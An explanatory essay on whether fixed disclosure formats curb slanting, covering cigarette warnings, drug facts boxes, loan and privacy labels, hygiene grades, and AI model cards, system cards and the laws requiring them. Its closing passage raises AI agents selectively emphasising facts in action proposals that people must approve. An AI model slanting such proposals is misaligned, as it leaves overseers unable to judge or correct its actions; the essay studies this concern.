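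American courts mostly judge compulsory commercial disclosures by one of two tests. The more lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and requires that the rule be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome. Under the stricter test, from *Central Hudson*, the government must prove that the measure directly advances a substantial interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Which test applies to a cigarette warning can therefore depend on whether the court considers a picture that provokes disgust or fear to be factual.

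The FDA's first set of pictures, issued in 2011, included a man smoking through a hole in his throat, a woman crying and a man in an "I QUIT" T-shirt. The agency had tested its designs online on 18,000 people, measuring among other things whether the pictures made them feel "depressed", "discouraged" or "afraid". In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012), a D.C. Circuit majority ruled that such pictures weren't purely factual. It said that the crying woman conveyed nothing about health, and that viewers might think the operation that left the man with a hole in his throat was a common result of smoking. The court applied the stricter test and struck down the rule, saying that the FDA hadn't provided "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce smoking. It didn't accept more thoughts about quitting as evidence that anyone would quit.

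Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had upheld the 2009 law itself a few months earlier. It reasoned that facts can upset people, or even "overwhelm reason", without turning into opinions. This is the better view, since a photograph of a cancerous lung is no less accurate because it is disgusting. But this reasoning does little to justify the picture of the crying woman, which contains hardly any medical information.

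The FDA seems to have learned from its defeat. Its second rule, from 2020, used realistic medical illustrations and included harms that fewer people know about, such as bladder cancer, cataracts and type 2 diabetes. People can learn more from a warning when their beliefs are wrong, as with Chilean cereals. The agency also stopped defending the pictures as a way to reduce smoking and said they were meant to improve public understanding. The Fifth Circuit accepted this. Judge Smith wrote in the court's opinion, *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (2024), that a reader's emotional reaction does not affect whether a statement is true, and that people would interpret each picture together with its text. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

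The companies then won on narrower grounds. Congress had listed nine warnings, but the FDA's rule had eleven. A Texas court postponed the rule, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement on August 18, 2026. Judge Willett held in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that the FDA probably had no power to add to the list. In a separate case, a Georgia court cancelled the whole rule in 2025 because the FDA hadn't disclosed important data before adopting it. The FDA has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit and filed its brief in January, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Government Says Vacatur Of Tobacco Graphic Warnings Rule Was Improper* (2026). As of late 2026, both orders stand, so the rule isn't in force.

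The FDA's change of purpose helped it on the First Amendment but later weakened its case against postponing the rule. Willett reasoned that a delay would do little harm to the public, because the FDA had said the rule wasn't meant to measurably reduce smoking.

### Is it wrong to persuade?

The companies' objection has substance. In their *Opposition to Rehearing Petition* after the 2012 ruling, they pointed out that the FDA's own study had found no measurable effect on what people knew about the risks. Brewer similarly found that beliefs barely changed. A 2007 Institute of Medicine report, which the FDA relied on, stated that the main aim of tobacco regulation is to discourage smoking rather than to promote informed choice. On this evidence, the 2011 pictures were mainly persuasion, and it is fair to ask why a company should have to print the government's advice not to buy its product.

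Public health advocates reply that people who know about a risk don't always act on it, especially if they are addicted. Many smokers want to quit and keep putting it off. A picture that makes them uncomfortable at the right moment may help them quit. But it also pushes smokers who are content to keep smoking to quit, and they have more reason to complain.

Robert Califf, a cardiologist and former head of the FDA, says in *Smoke and Mirrors* (2026) that 140 countries require picture warnings and that delay in the United States may already have led to thousands of deaths. The number of countries shows that the policy is popular with governments, but not that it works. Califf also regrets that the 2020 rule contains no estimate of lives saved, but after 2012 the FDA had a strong legal reason not to rest its case on one.

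Even a small effect could be worth having. As a rough calculation, suppose pictures lead an extra 6 in every 100 smokers to try to quit, as in Brewer's trial, and that one in 20 of those attempts lasts. That is only 3 extra quitters per 1,000 smokers, but Califf puts the number of American smokers at almost 30 million, so it would come to about 90,000 people. He reports that the FDA estimated the cost of the rule at 1.6 billion dollars over ten years, or roughly 18,000 dollars for each person who quits. That would be cheap for a change that can add years to someone's life. The cost per quitter would be much higher if the extra attempts were half-hearted and failed more often than usual, and a four-week trial can't rule that out.

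## Does a fixed format stop the discloser from slanting the message?

A fixed format can force a discloser to state a fact it would rather leave out. The best evidence comes from drug advertising, where adding a table of benefits and harms led far more people to choose the better of two drugs. But a format controls only what is on the form. Disclosers have handed forms over late, surrounded them with upbeat messages, rounded figures down to zero and filled in fields wrongly, and most of these tactics don't require a false statement.

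### A table for drug advertisements

US rules require drug advertisements to summarize the drug's effectiveness, but the FDA takes this to mean what the drug is for, not how well it works. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, report that only 13% of the magazine advertisements they examined gave any figures on benefits, and those figures tended to make the benefits look larger than they were. One advertisement claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. Over four years, 2.8% of patients not taking the drug had a stroke, compared with 1.5% of patients taking it. The claim is correct, but the drug prevented a stroke in only about one patient in 77.

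An advertisement for Abilify, an antipsychotic that some people with depression take alongside an antidepressant, gave no figures on benefits. It listed akathisia, a severe restlessness, with headaches and nausea. In the trials, 25% of patients on Abilify had akathisia, compared with 4% on a placebo. Depression scores improved by only 3 points more on Abilify than on a placebo, on a 60-point scale.

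Schwartz and Woloshin's remedy is the drug facts box, a one-page table of what happened to people who took the drug and people who didn't. They and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomized trials of it in 2009, which Wiencke describes in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with invented names but real trial data. The advertisements included drug facts boxes for 109 people and the usual small-print summary of risks for the other 122. In the box group, 70% recognized that one drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the others. Schwartz and Woloshin report that 68% of the box group chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others.

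The second trial used two heart drugs. It had 219 participants, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. Among participants who saw the box, 72% correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack. Among those who did not see it, 9% got this right, and 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These are very large effects, but the comparison was uneven because the usual summary contained no figures on benefits, so the people who got it could only guess. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the layout more strictly by giving 2,305 people in the United Kingdom the same facts about antibiotics for ear infections or about flu vaccines, either in a table or in ordinary sentences. The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, so the average person in the table group did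 better than roughly 65% of the text group. Six weeks later the advantage had shrunk to 0.12. As the researchers had predicted, the format made no difference to which treatment people would recommend to a relative, because neither topic had an obviously right answer.

Together, the trials suggest that most of the drug facts box's advantage comes from making the advertiser include the missing numbers. Arranging them in a table helps too, but much less.

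### Why the FDA turned it down

In 2010 Congress told the FDA to decide whether a standardized table of benefits and risks in drug advertisements would improve decisions, and to propose a rule if so. The agency's final report, *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, concluded that no single format would work for all drugs, so the FDA proposed no rule.

The FDA's own experiments had gone fairly well. In one, 5,068 people with heartburn saw different versions of an advertisement. Depending on the question, 75% to 89% of those who got percentages reported them correctly, compared with 0% to 23% of those who got no figures. In another, about 4,800 people with high cholesterol answered from memory. Among those who saw a print advertisement with figures, 42% knew how many patients out of 100 the drug would help, compared with 3% of those who saw one without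 figures.

The figures didn't change people's general attitude to the drug or their interest in taking it, but they did help people tell a good drug from a poor one. People who saw figures for a highly effective drug liked it more than people who saw figures for a weak one. The figures also misled people slightly. Participants generally thought the more effective drug was safer, although the risks were identical.

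The FDA's main objection was practical. Eight of its medical officers had tried writing boxes in an earlier pilot. They liked the idea but found the boxes hard to write for drugs that had several uses or whose trials measured different things in different patients. Schwartz and Woloshin would write a separate box for each use and base the patient's version on the longest and largest trial that measured outcomes patients care about. The FDA warned that simply picking the largest or most recent trial could give a skewed picture.

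Choosing the trial is a real problem, because whoever picks it also decides what to emphasize. But without a box, the advertiser makes that choice. The FDA also conceded that a table could work for drugs with one use and straightforward trials, and it could have started with those. Schwartz and Woloshin have a financial interest in the idea, since they co-founded and own shares in Informulary, a company built around it.

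### The form that stays behind the counter

A standardized format can't help a customer who never receives it. In *Financial (Dis-)Information*, Giné and Mazer describe how trained auditors posed as low-income customers at banks and other lenders in Ghana, Mexico and Peru. The auditors made 529 visits in Peru alone, according to IPA's *Shopping for Financial Products in Peru*. They followed scripts that varied their apparent knowledge of finance, the size of the loan they wanted and whether they mentioned a competitor's offer.

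| Share of the total cost disclosed | Loan | Everyday savings account |
|---|---|---|
| By staff, without being asked | 18% | 29% |
| In printed materials | 20% | 35% |

The costs staff volunteered had no correlation with the product's actual cost, so customers couldn't use them even as a rough guide to which products were expensive. For printed materials, the correlation was 0.27. Mexican law also required institutions to offer a basic account without the usual fees, but staff offered it in only 2 of 54 visits by auditors who wanted an everyday account.

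Peru had much stricter transparency rules than Ghana, yet staff in all three countries behaved similarly. Giné and Mazer think this is probably because staff have incentives to sell the more profitable products. In the audit, little of the information reached customers who didn't know what to ask, though the audit can't show what would have happened without the disclosure rules.

Richer countries have the same problem. In 2023 the European Banking Authority coordinated 340 undercover visits to 37 financial institutions, 90 of them online. Under EU law, people choosing a payment account should get a standard document listing its fees. EBA (2023) found that 63% of the institutions didn't provide it during branch visits and 69% didn't provide it online. Some institutions might have provided it later, since the shoppers stopped before signing anything, but by then it would be little help in comparing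 banks.

### Competing with the sales pitch

Some firms deliver the required message but make it easy to miss. Australian payday lenders, for example, had to display a warning on their websites about the cost of small loans. According to the Australian and Dutch regulators, a consumer group found in 2013 that some lenders put the warning at the bottom of the page, where borrowers could apply without scrolling past it. Others partly covered it with an unrelated message, or showed it only after borrowers had entered their contact details and had probably decided to apply.

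A product's name can influence buyers more than the document that describes it. Some Australians bought "capital guaranteed" investments believing they would get all their money back, but the guarantee applied only under certain conditions. In the Netherlands, the usual name for an interest-only mortgage means roughly "repayment-free". About three in ten borrowers with one weren't fully aware they would still owe the whole loan at the end.

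Sellers can also wear buyers down. Australian car dealers offered insurance at the end of a long day, after the buyer had already chosen a car, extras and a loan. Some staff spent up to 40 minutes filling in application forms the buyer hadn't asked for, which made it awkward to refuse.

Small design choices matter even inside a fixed format. Australian pension funds have to publish a one-page "dashboard" of returns, risks and other facts. In laboratory tests, Hazel Bateman and colleagues found that the pie chart of a fund's assets influenced people more than anything else on the page, although the dashboard was meant to make them weigh risk against return. People seemed to prefer an even spread of slices, so a fund could make itself more attractive by relabelling or regrouping its assets without changing its investments, though the experiments don't show that any fund has done so.

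### Rounding down to zero

Manufacturers can round small amounts down to zero on US nutrition labels, and the amounts depend on the serving size. A Tic Tac is mostly sugar, but a serving is one mint, which weighs just under half a gram. Amounts under half a gram count as zero, so the label can list 0 grams of sugar.

The same rule applied to trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. In a 2014 study, Jenifer Clapp and colleagues at New York City's health department looked at 4,340 top-selling packaged foods. Of those that contained partially hydrogenated oil, the main artificial source of trans fat, 84% listed 0 grams of trans fat. If a serving of cookies has 0.4 grams, someone who eats five servings gets 2 grams from a package labeled 0 grams. The manufacturer hasn't broken any rule, and the official format makes the zero look more trustworthy than it would in an advertisement. Careful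 readers could still find the oil in the ingredient list.

### Did hygiene grades keep people out of hospital?

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants in January 1998, after a television report on dirty kitchens. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, and 90 points earned an A, 80 a B and 70 a C. The grade went on a card in the window. In 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, that customers became more attentive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

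The hospital figures mattered most, because hospitals aren't tempted to adjust their numbers to help a restaurant. Higher inspection scores don't prove that kitchens are cleaner, since an inspector who has counted 89 points may be tempted to add one more so that the owner doesn't have to post a B in the window.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the hospital figures with better data in 2019 and found that the evidence didn't support the 20% fall. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had occurred in southern California before the grades began. Admissions there had been unusually high, so they were likely to fall even without the grades. The same analysis showed the same apparent benefit in other southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

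This removes the best evidence that the grades improved health, although it doesn't show that they failed. Customers may still have moved to cleaner restaurants, but the higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both.

San Diego illustrates the worry about inspectors. The great majority of its restaurants have an A, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite as evidence that grades become distorted. Jin replied in The Regulatory Review, before the re-analysis appeared, that firms game a disclosure only if they expect it to affect their business. She would study the gaming and close the loopholes rather than drop the grades. She also pointed out that a cluster of good results can be genuine. Rollover ratings for SUVs bunched together too, possibly because the cars had improved.

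Jin is right that gaming shows disclosers care about the result. But their concern helps diners only if cleaning the kitchen is easier than getting a generous score. And if almost every restaurant has an A, the grade can't help diners choose between them, even if every A is deserved.

### Labels that developers fill in themselves

Apple has required a privacy label for apps in its App Store since December 2020. The label lists the kinds of data an app collects and what each kind is used for. Apple designed the format, but app developers supply the answers, and the label included a notice that Apple hadn't verified them.

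In a 2022 study, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared Apple's privacy labels with the apps' actual behaviour. About a fifth of the apps were labelled as collecting no data. Of those, around 80% contained code from at least one tracking company, and more than two thirds contacted a known tracking company when first opened. The label was therefore a poor guide to what these apps did. Not every mismatch is a false label, though, because the code may not always have been active and Apple's definition of collecting data has exceptions.

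Some of this is honest error rather than slant. Tianshi Li and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels and found that they misunderstood the questions, sometimes declaring too little and sometimes too much. Apps often include code written by other companies, and a developer may not know what data it sends. Users are misled whether or not the error is deliberate, but penalties alone won't fix errors that developers don't know they are making.

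### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Advisers who earn a commission often have to say so, so that clients will treat the advice with more caution. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar. Each guesser saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more for an accurate guess suggested about 16 dollars on average, while those who earned more for a high guess suggested about 20 dollars. When the guesser was also told about the incentive for a high guess, advisers suggested about 24 dollars. Guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

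Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the client to discount what they say, or because they feel that having warned the client makes biased advice fair. The Australian and Dutch regulators add that disclosure can backfire with clients. Some trust an adviser more for being candid, while others trust the advice less but follow it anyway because refusing would look like an accusation.

Later experiments found limits to the effect. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers could turn down a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to turn it down, and their advice improved. In 2019 Sah found that disclosure could also reduce bias where a professional norm of putting the client first was prominent. Disclosure seems most likely to backfire when the adviser can't avoid the conflict and remains free to adjust the advice. The stakes in these experiments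 were small, so they are better evidence that the effect can happen than of how often it does. They suggest that putting one compulsory statement next to a free-form recommendation is risky, since the discloser can strengthen the recommendation to compensate.

### What makes slanting harder

Who works out the answers matters a great deal. Schwartz and Woloshin wanted FDA reviewers to write the drug facts boxes from the trial data they had already examined. Drug makers, by contrast, draft their own labels for the FDA to approve. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that labels for new cancer drugs reported fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important. But taking the job away from the company isn't enough by itself. The FDA's own public summary of tarlatamab, a lung cancer drug, doesn't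 mention that the main trial had no control group. And the European investment forecasts were misleading even though regulators had prescribed the formula.

Someone also has to check the answers, preferably someone who gains nothing from a good result. Outside researchers could test privacy labels because they could observe apps' data traffic, but they couldn't make anyone correct a label. Checks are most useful near a cut-off, where a small change in the figures brings a large reward. Chilean food companies moved many products to just below the warning limits, mostly by actually changing the recipes. A restaurant with 89 points, just short of a better grade, has the same incentive and can gain a point more easily than a food company can change a recipe.

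An omission also has to be easy to see. In 2011 Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades. According to The Regulatory Review, only 57.6% of inspections led to a grade online, and 48% of the restaurants that withheld theirs had earned an A, so diners could infer very little from a missing grade. A missing grade is suspicious when posting is compulsory. Similarly, a blank is hard to overlook in a table that has a row for benefits.

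Vague words can hide almost as much information as a blank space. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh rewrote the FDA's patient handout for mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. The new handout said that 48% of patients get a fever and 43% get a headache, instead of calling both common, according to the university's School of Medicine in *Updated Drug Information Handout Outdoes FDA’s Version*. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, a randomized trial with 311 women, found that those who read the new handout averaged 6.3 on a comprehension test, compared with 5.4 for the FDA's version and 5.5 for the drug vendor's. The FDA's handout was easier to read than the vendor's, but women understood it no better.

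A fixed format does not control what the discloser says outside the form. Under Dutch regulators' policy, an advertisement may not call a product's risk "relatively low" if the compulsory risk indicator shows that the product is very risky. A regulator can enforce such a rule fairly easily against a printed slogan, but would struggle to apply it to a product's name, the timing of an offer or a salesperson's reassuring tone.

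## Are model cards and datasheets for AI filled in and used?

A model card is a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes what the model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. A datasheet similarly describes a dataset, the collection of text, images or other examples that developers use to train or test a model. Researchers proposed both in 2018, and both were voluntary at first.

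Developers have widely adopted model cards but fill them in selectively. Models with cards account for most downloads from the largest public collection of models, but the cards describe training far more often than limitations. Laws in Europe and California now require some of this information, while the US government is withdrawing a similar requirement for medical software. There is very little evidence that anyone makes better decisions after reading these documents.

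### What each section is for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card because buyers were learning about serious faults only after they started using a model. Some commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to a third of darker-skinned women. An overall error rate can hide this gap. If a company tested such a system on 900 lighter-skinned men with a 1% error rate and 100 darker-skinned women with a 33% error rate, it could truthfully advertise an overall error rate of 4.2%.

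A card should be one or two pages long and have nine sections.

| Section | What the developer writes | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version and under what licence | Relying on an old version, or missing a conflict of interest |
| Intended use | The expected purposes and users, and uses that are out of scope | Using the model for a job it wasn't built for |
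| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Assuming it works equally well for everyone |
| Metrics | The measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them | Being misled by a flattering measure |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing it | Trusting an unrepresentative test |
| Training data | As much as the developer can share | Overlooking biases the model may have learned |
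| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Missing a weak result inside a good average |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and attempts to reduce them | Ignoring harms that test scores don't capture |
| Caveats and recommendations | Other concerns, such as groups missing from the tests | Mistaking a gap in the testing for a good result |

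Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a model that detects smiles. The card lists cartoon effects as a suitable use and rules out reading emotions. Its results by group show that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other people.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is based on a practice in electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Its questions follow the life cycle of a dataset.

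| Section | Typical questions | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, why, and who paid? | Hidden interests |
| Composition | What does it contain, what is missing, and can it identify people? | Using unrepresentative or private data unawares |
| Collection process | How did the creators get the data, and did people consent? | Building on data that people never agreed to give |
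| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators change, and did they keep the original? | Mistaking edited data for raw data |
| Uses | What have people used it for, and what should they avoid? | Unsuitable uses |
| Distribution | Who can have it, and under what licence? | Breaking legal restrictions |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how will users find out? | Relying on outdated data |

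Datasheets are also meant to make a dataset's creators think. Gebru and colleagues ask creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also oppose automating the answers, because answering the questions is supposed to make the creators think. A datasheet could therefore do some good even if no outsider read it.

Neither model cards nor datasheets have a fully fixed format. The discloser can adapt the questions, leave some out and choose which tests to report. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and that nobody was likely to standardize cards strictly enough to prevent misleading results, at least in the near term. They also recommended outside audits.

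When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section. So the researchers deleted that section and spread factual questions on the same subjects through the rest of the datasheet. The model card kept its separate section on ethics.

### What developers leave out

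Most audits use Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. A model's card is also its front page on the site, so visitors don't have to search for it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the site as of October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keywords to detect which subjects each card covered.

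| Subject | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Few model cards had an environmental section, and about 85% of those sections contained standard text from tools that build a model and draft part of its card automatically. Gebru and colleagues would have disliked this method, but it did provide a figure.

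Some of this is probably selective emphasis, but limitations are also harder to write about than training settings, which a developer can copy from the code. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Hugging Face in which people found the risks section the hardest to complete. Even a completed section can serve the developer more than the user. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model in a finished product.

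In a smaller audit, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that 39.62% of models and 28.48% of datasets on Hugging Face had documentation in July 2022. They then read a random sample of 378 model cards. Only 0.3%, or one card, had a section on ethical considerations, and 31% had a heading for intended use with nothing under it.

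The dataset results are better evidence about fixed formats, because Hugging Face enforced a template and every card had the main headings. Only 9% of cards had any content under the heading on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, bias and other limitations, and 12% described the people who labelled the data. Compulsory headings evidently didn't produce answers when developers could publish with the sections left blank. Blanks were so common that a user could infer very little from any one of them.

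By June 2024, many more model cards had headings with no real content under them. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 456,545 models that seemed ready to use and found a heading about risks for 21.6% of them. The share fell to 2.2% when they excluded placeholder text such as "More information needed", so counting headings alone would have overstated disclosure about tenfold.

They also studied 789 language models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, which ranked entries by their average score on six tests. After adjusting for differences such as model size and team size, they found that the odds that a card described the model's risks were 53% lower for each standard deviation of extra accuracy. If the card for a model of average accuracy had a 10% chance of describing risks, the card for a model one standard deviation more accurate would have about a 5% chance.

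This correlation isn't surprising, because the leaderboard rewarded accuracy but not disclosure. But it doesn't establish causation, and the sample excluded models without open information about their training data. Testing itself doesn't seem to reduce disclosure. In a broader sample of about 7,100 models, the odds that a model's documentation described risks were about two and a half times as high if it had published test results.

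In a more recent count, *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found that 753,881 of 2.3 million models, or 33%, had no card in December 2025. The share was 57% in October 2022. However, much of the growth in cards may consist of unfilled templates, because the two most frequent words across all the cards, excluding common ones like "the", were "information" and "needed".

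Bajcsy and Keyrouz also compared the cards with draft standard templates from a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A card passed their easier test if at least a quarter of one of its headings matched a heading in the template. Only 21 of the 39 cards for very popular models passed, and 32 of the 92 for more ordinary ones. The draft is meant to become one standard for everybody, but developers don't yet write their cards to a common standard.

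Reminders may help data scientists fill in model cards. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a tool that prompts them to complete the card, especially the parts on ethics, while they are still building the model. In a small laboratory study, the tool seemed to improve what they wrote.

### What the leading laboratories publish

The companies with the most capable models usually publish a document that is longer and broader than model cards were originally meant to be. It is often called a system card, and it covers safety tests and safeguards as well as the model itself. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, ran to about 120 pages, which would take four hours to read at two minutes a page.

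Each company decides what goes into its system card and when to publish it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing its model card. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. System cards are even less common for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, found agent-specific system cards for only 4 of 30 prominent agents.

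The broadest comparison of companies is an annual index that awards each company up to 100 points for disclosing how it builds, tests and distributes its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release.

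Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being more capable, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether this has happened.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop probably exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers added indicators and made several others stricter. The 2024 index also covered only companies that had agreed to submit a report, whereas in 2025 the researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies. There was some real backsliding, though. AI21 Labs published its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

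The index has also led companies to disclose more. In 2024, when the researchers asked companies for reports, each company published new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. The researchers seem to have got more information out of these companies by scoring them than millions of ordinary users had. But their influence has limits. Five of the largest developers all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of fairness and other aspects of responsible AI.

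### Laws that require documentation

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the Act largely exempts open-source projects but encourages them to use model cards and datasheets. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. The form has fields for the model's design, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption, some of which most Hugging Face cards leave out.

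The public can't see the completed form. Each field is marked for the EU's AI Office, national regulators or companies that build products on the model, and regulators receive their parts only on request. These readers are better than a hurried member of the public, because they have the expertise to understand the answers and regulators can demand more information. But outside researchers can't audit the forms as they have audited Hugging Face. The Act also requires a public summary of the training data, which is the closest it comes to a fixed-format datasheet, and the European Commission has written a template for it.

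Most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both still have to obey the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, on August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on their index, but the code was so new that those companies had probably been more open before signing.

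Two California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. Like a datasheet, the summary must include where the data came from, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and how the developer cleaned it. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers the most powerful models. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in a system card. The state can seek up to one million dollars per violation of SB 53.

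Both California laws specify what developers must disclose but let them choose the layout, an approach that worked poorly for Peru's loan statements. The lack of a standard layout may matter less to a journalist who has a day to spend on a system card than to a company that has to compare five models in a morning.

The United States had a stricter rule for one kind of AI and is now dropping it. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) published new conditions for certifying health records software. Certified software supports more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

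From January 2025, software makers that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users access to 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these, including who paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it worked. The agency called the 31 facts together the "AI model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

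ONC proposed abolishing the model card requirement in December 2025, less than a year after it began. It argued partly that nobody had shown the cards to be useful in clinical practice (summarized by the law firm Reed Smith in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*) and partly that the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The final rule, which the agency announced on October 26, 2026, is much milder overall and removes 14 certification criteria instead of 34. It still abolishes the model card requirement, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect in late December.

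The lack of evidence is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show the cards were useless. A hospital may choose a sepsis tool only once in several years, so little evidence was likely to appear within a few months. The agency could have asked hospitals whether they had opened the cards, or compared purchases before and after January 2025. The requirement is now ending, which will make it harder to find out whether the cards were useful.

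### Does anyone decide differently?

The closest thing to a test with real users is an experiment that Liang and colleagues ran on Hugging Face. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes and came to roughly 600 words. They added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a comparison group. The estimated effect is

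effect = change in downloads with new cards − change in downloads without them

Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the later batch and did not change significantly in the comparison group. For the 26 models in the earlier batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group, so the estimated effect was about zero.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. With so few models, a burst of interest in two or three of them could explain the difference between the batches. The experiment is weak evidence that a card can attract users.

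Downloads are also an odd measure of a model card's success, because a good card should turn some users away from unsuitable models. If a hospital read that a model had never been tested on children and chose another, the card would have worked, but downloads would have fallen. A rise in downloads might mean only that the new cards had clearer instructions or made the models look more professional.

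The correlational evidence is also inconclusive. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that among ordinary models, those whose cards used more of the draft templates' vocabulary had somewhat more downloads (a rank correlation of 0.33), but they found no relationship among the most popular models. The correlation may exist because developers of successful models have more time to write. The word counts also look unreliable, since "available" and "number" supposedly appear in none of the 1.6 million cards.

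There is better evidence that specialists will read a datasheet when they have one. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with a dataset she had chosen for its ethical problems. Eleven of them had a datasheet. They opened it and mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the engineers without one. That supports Gebru and colleagues' hope that the questions would make people think, though these engineers were only reading the answers. But they knew that a researcher was listening, and noticing a problem is easier than giving up a convenient dataset because of it.

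The loan experiment in Mexico and Peru would be easy to adapt to model cards. Researchers could give people a task and five models, only one of which suits the task, and see whether they choose better with model cards than with the developers' marketing. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

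## Would a fixed template curb selective emphasis in an AI's proposals?

Some AI agents must get a person's approval before they take a risky step, such as deleting data or spending money. The agent writes the action proposal, and the person often can't easily foresee the consequences, so their decision depends heavily on what the agent mentions.

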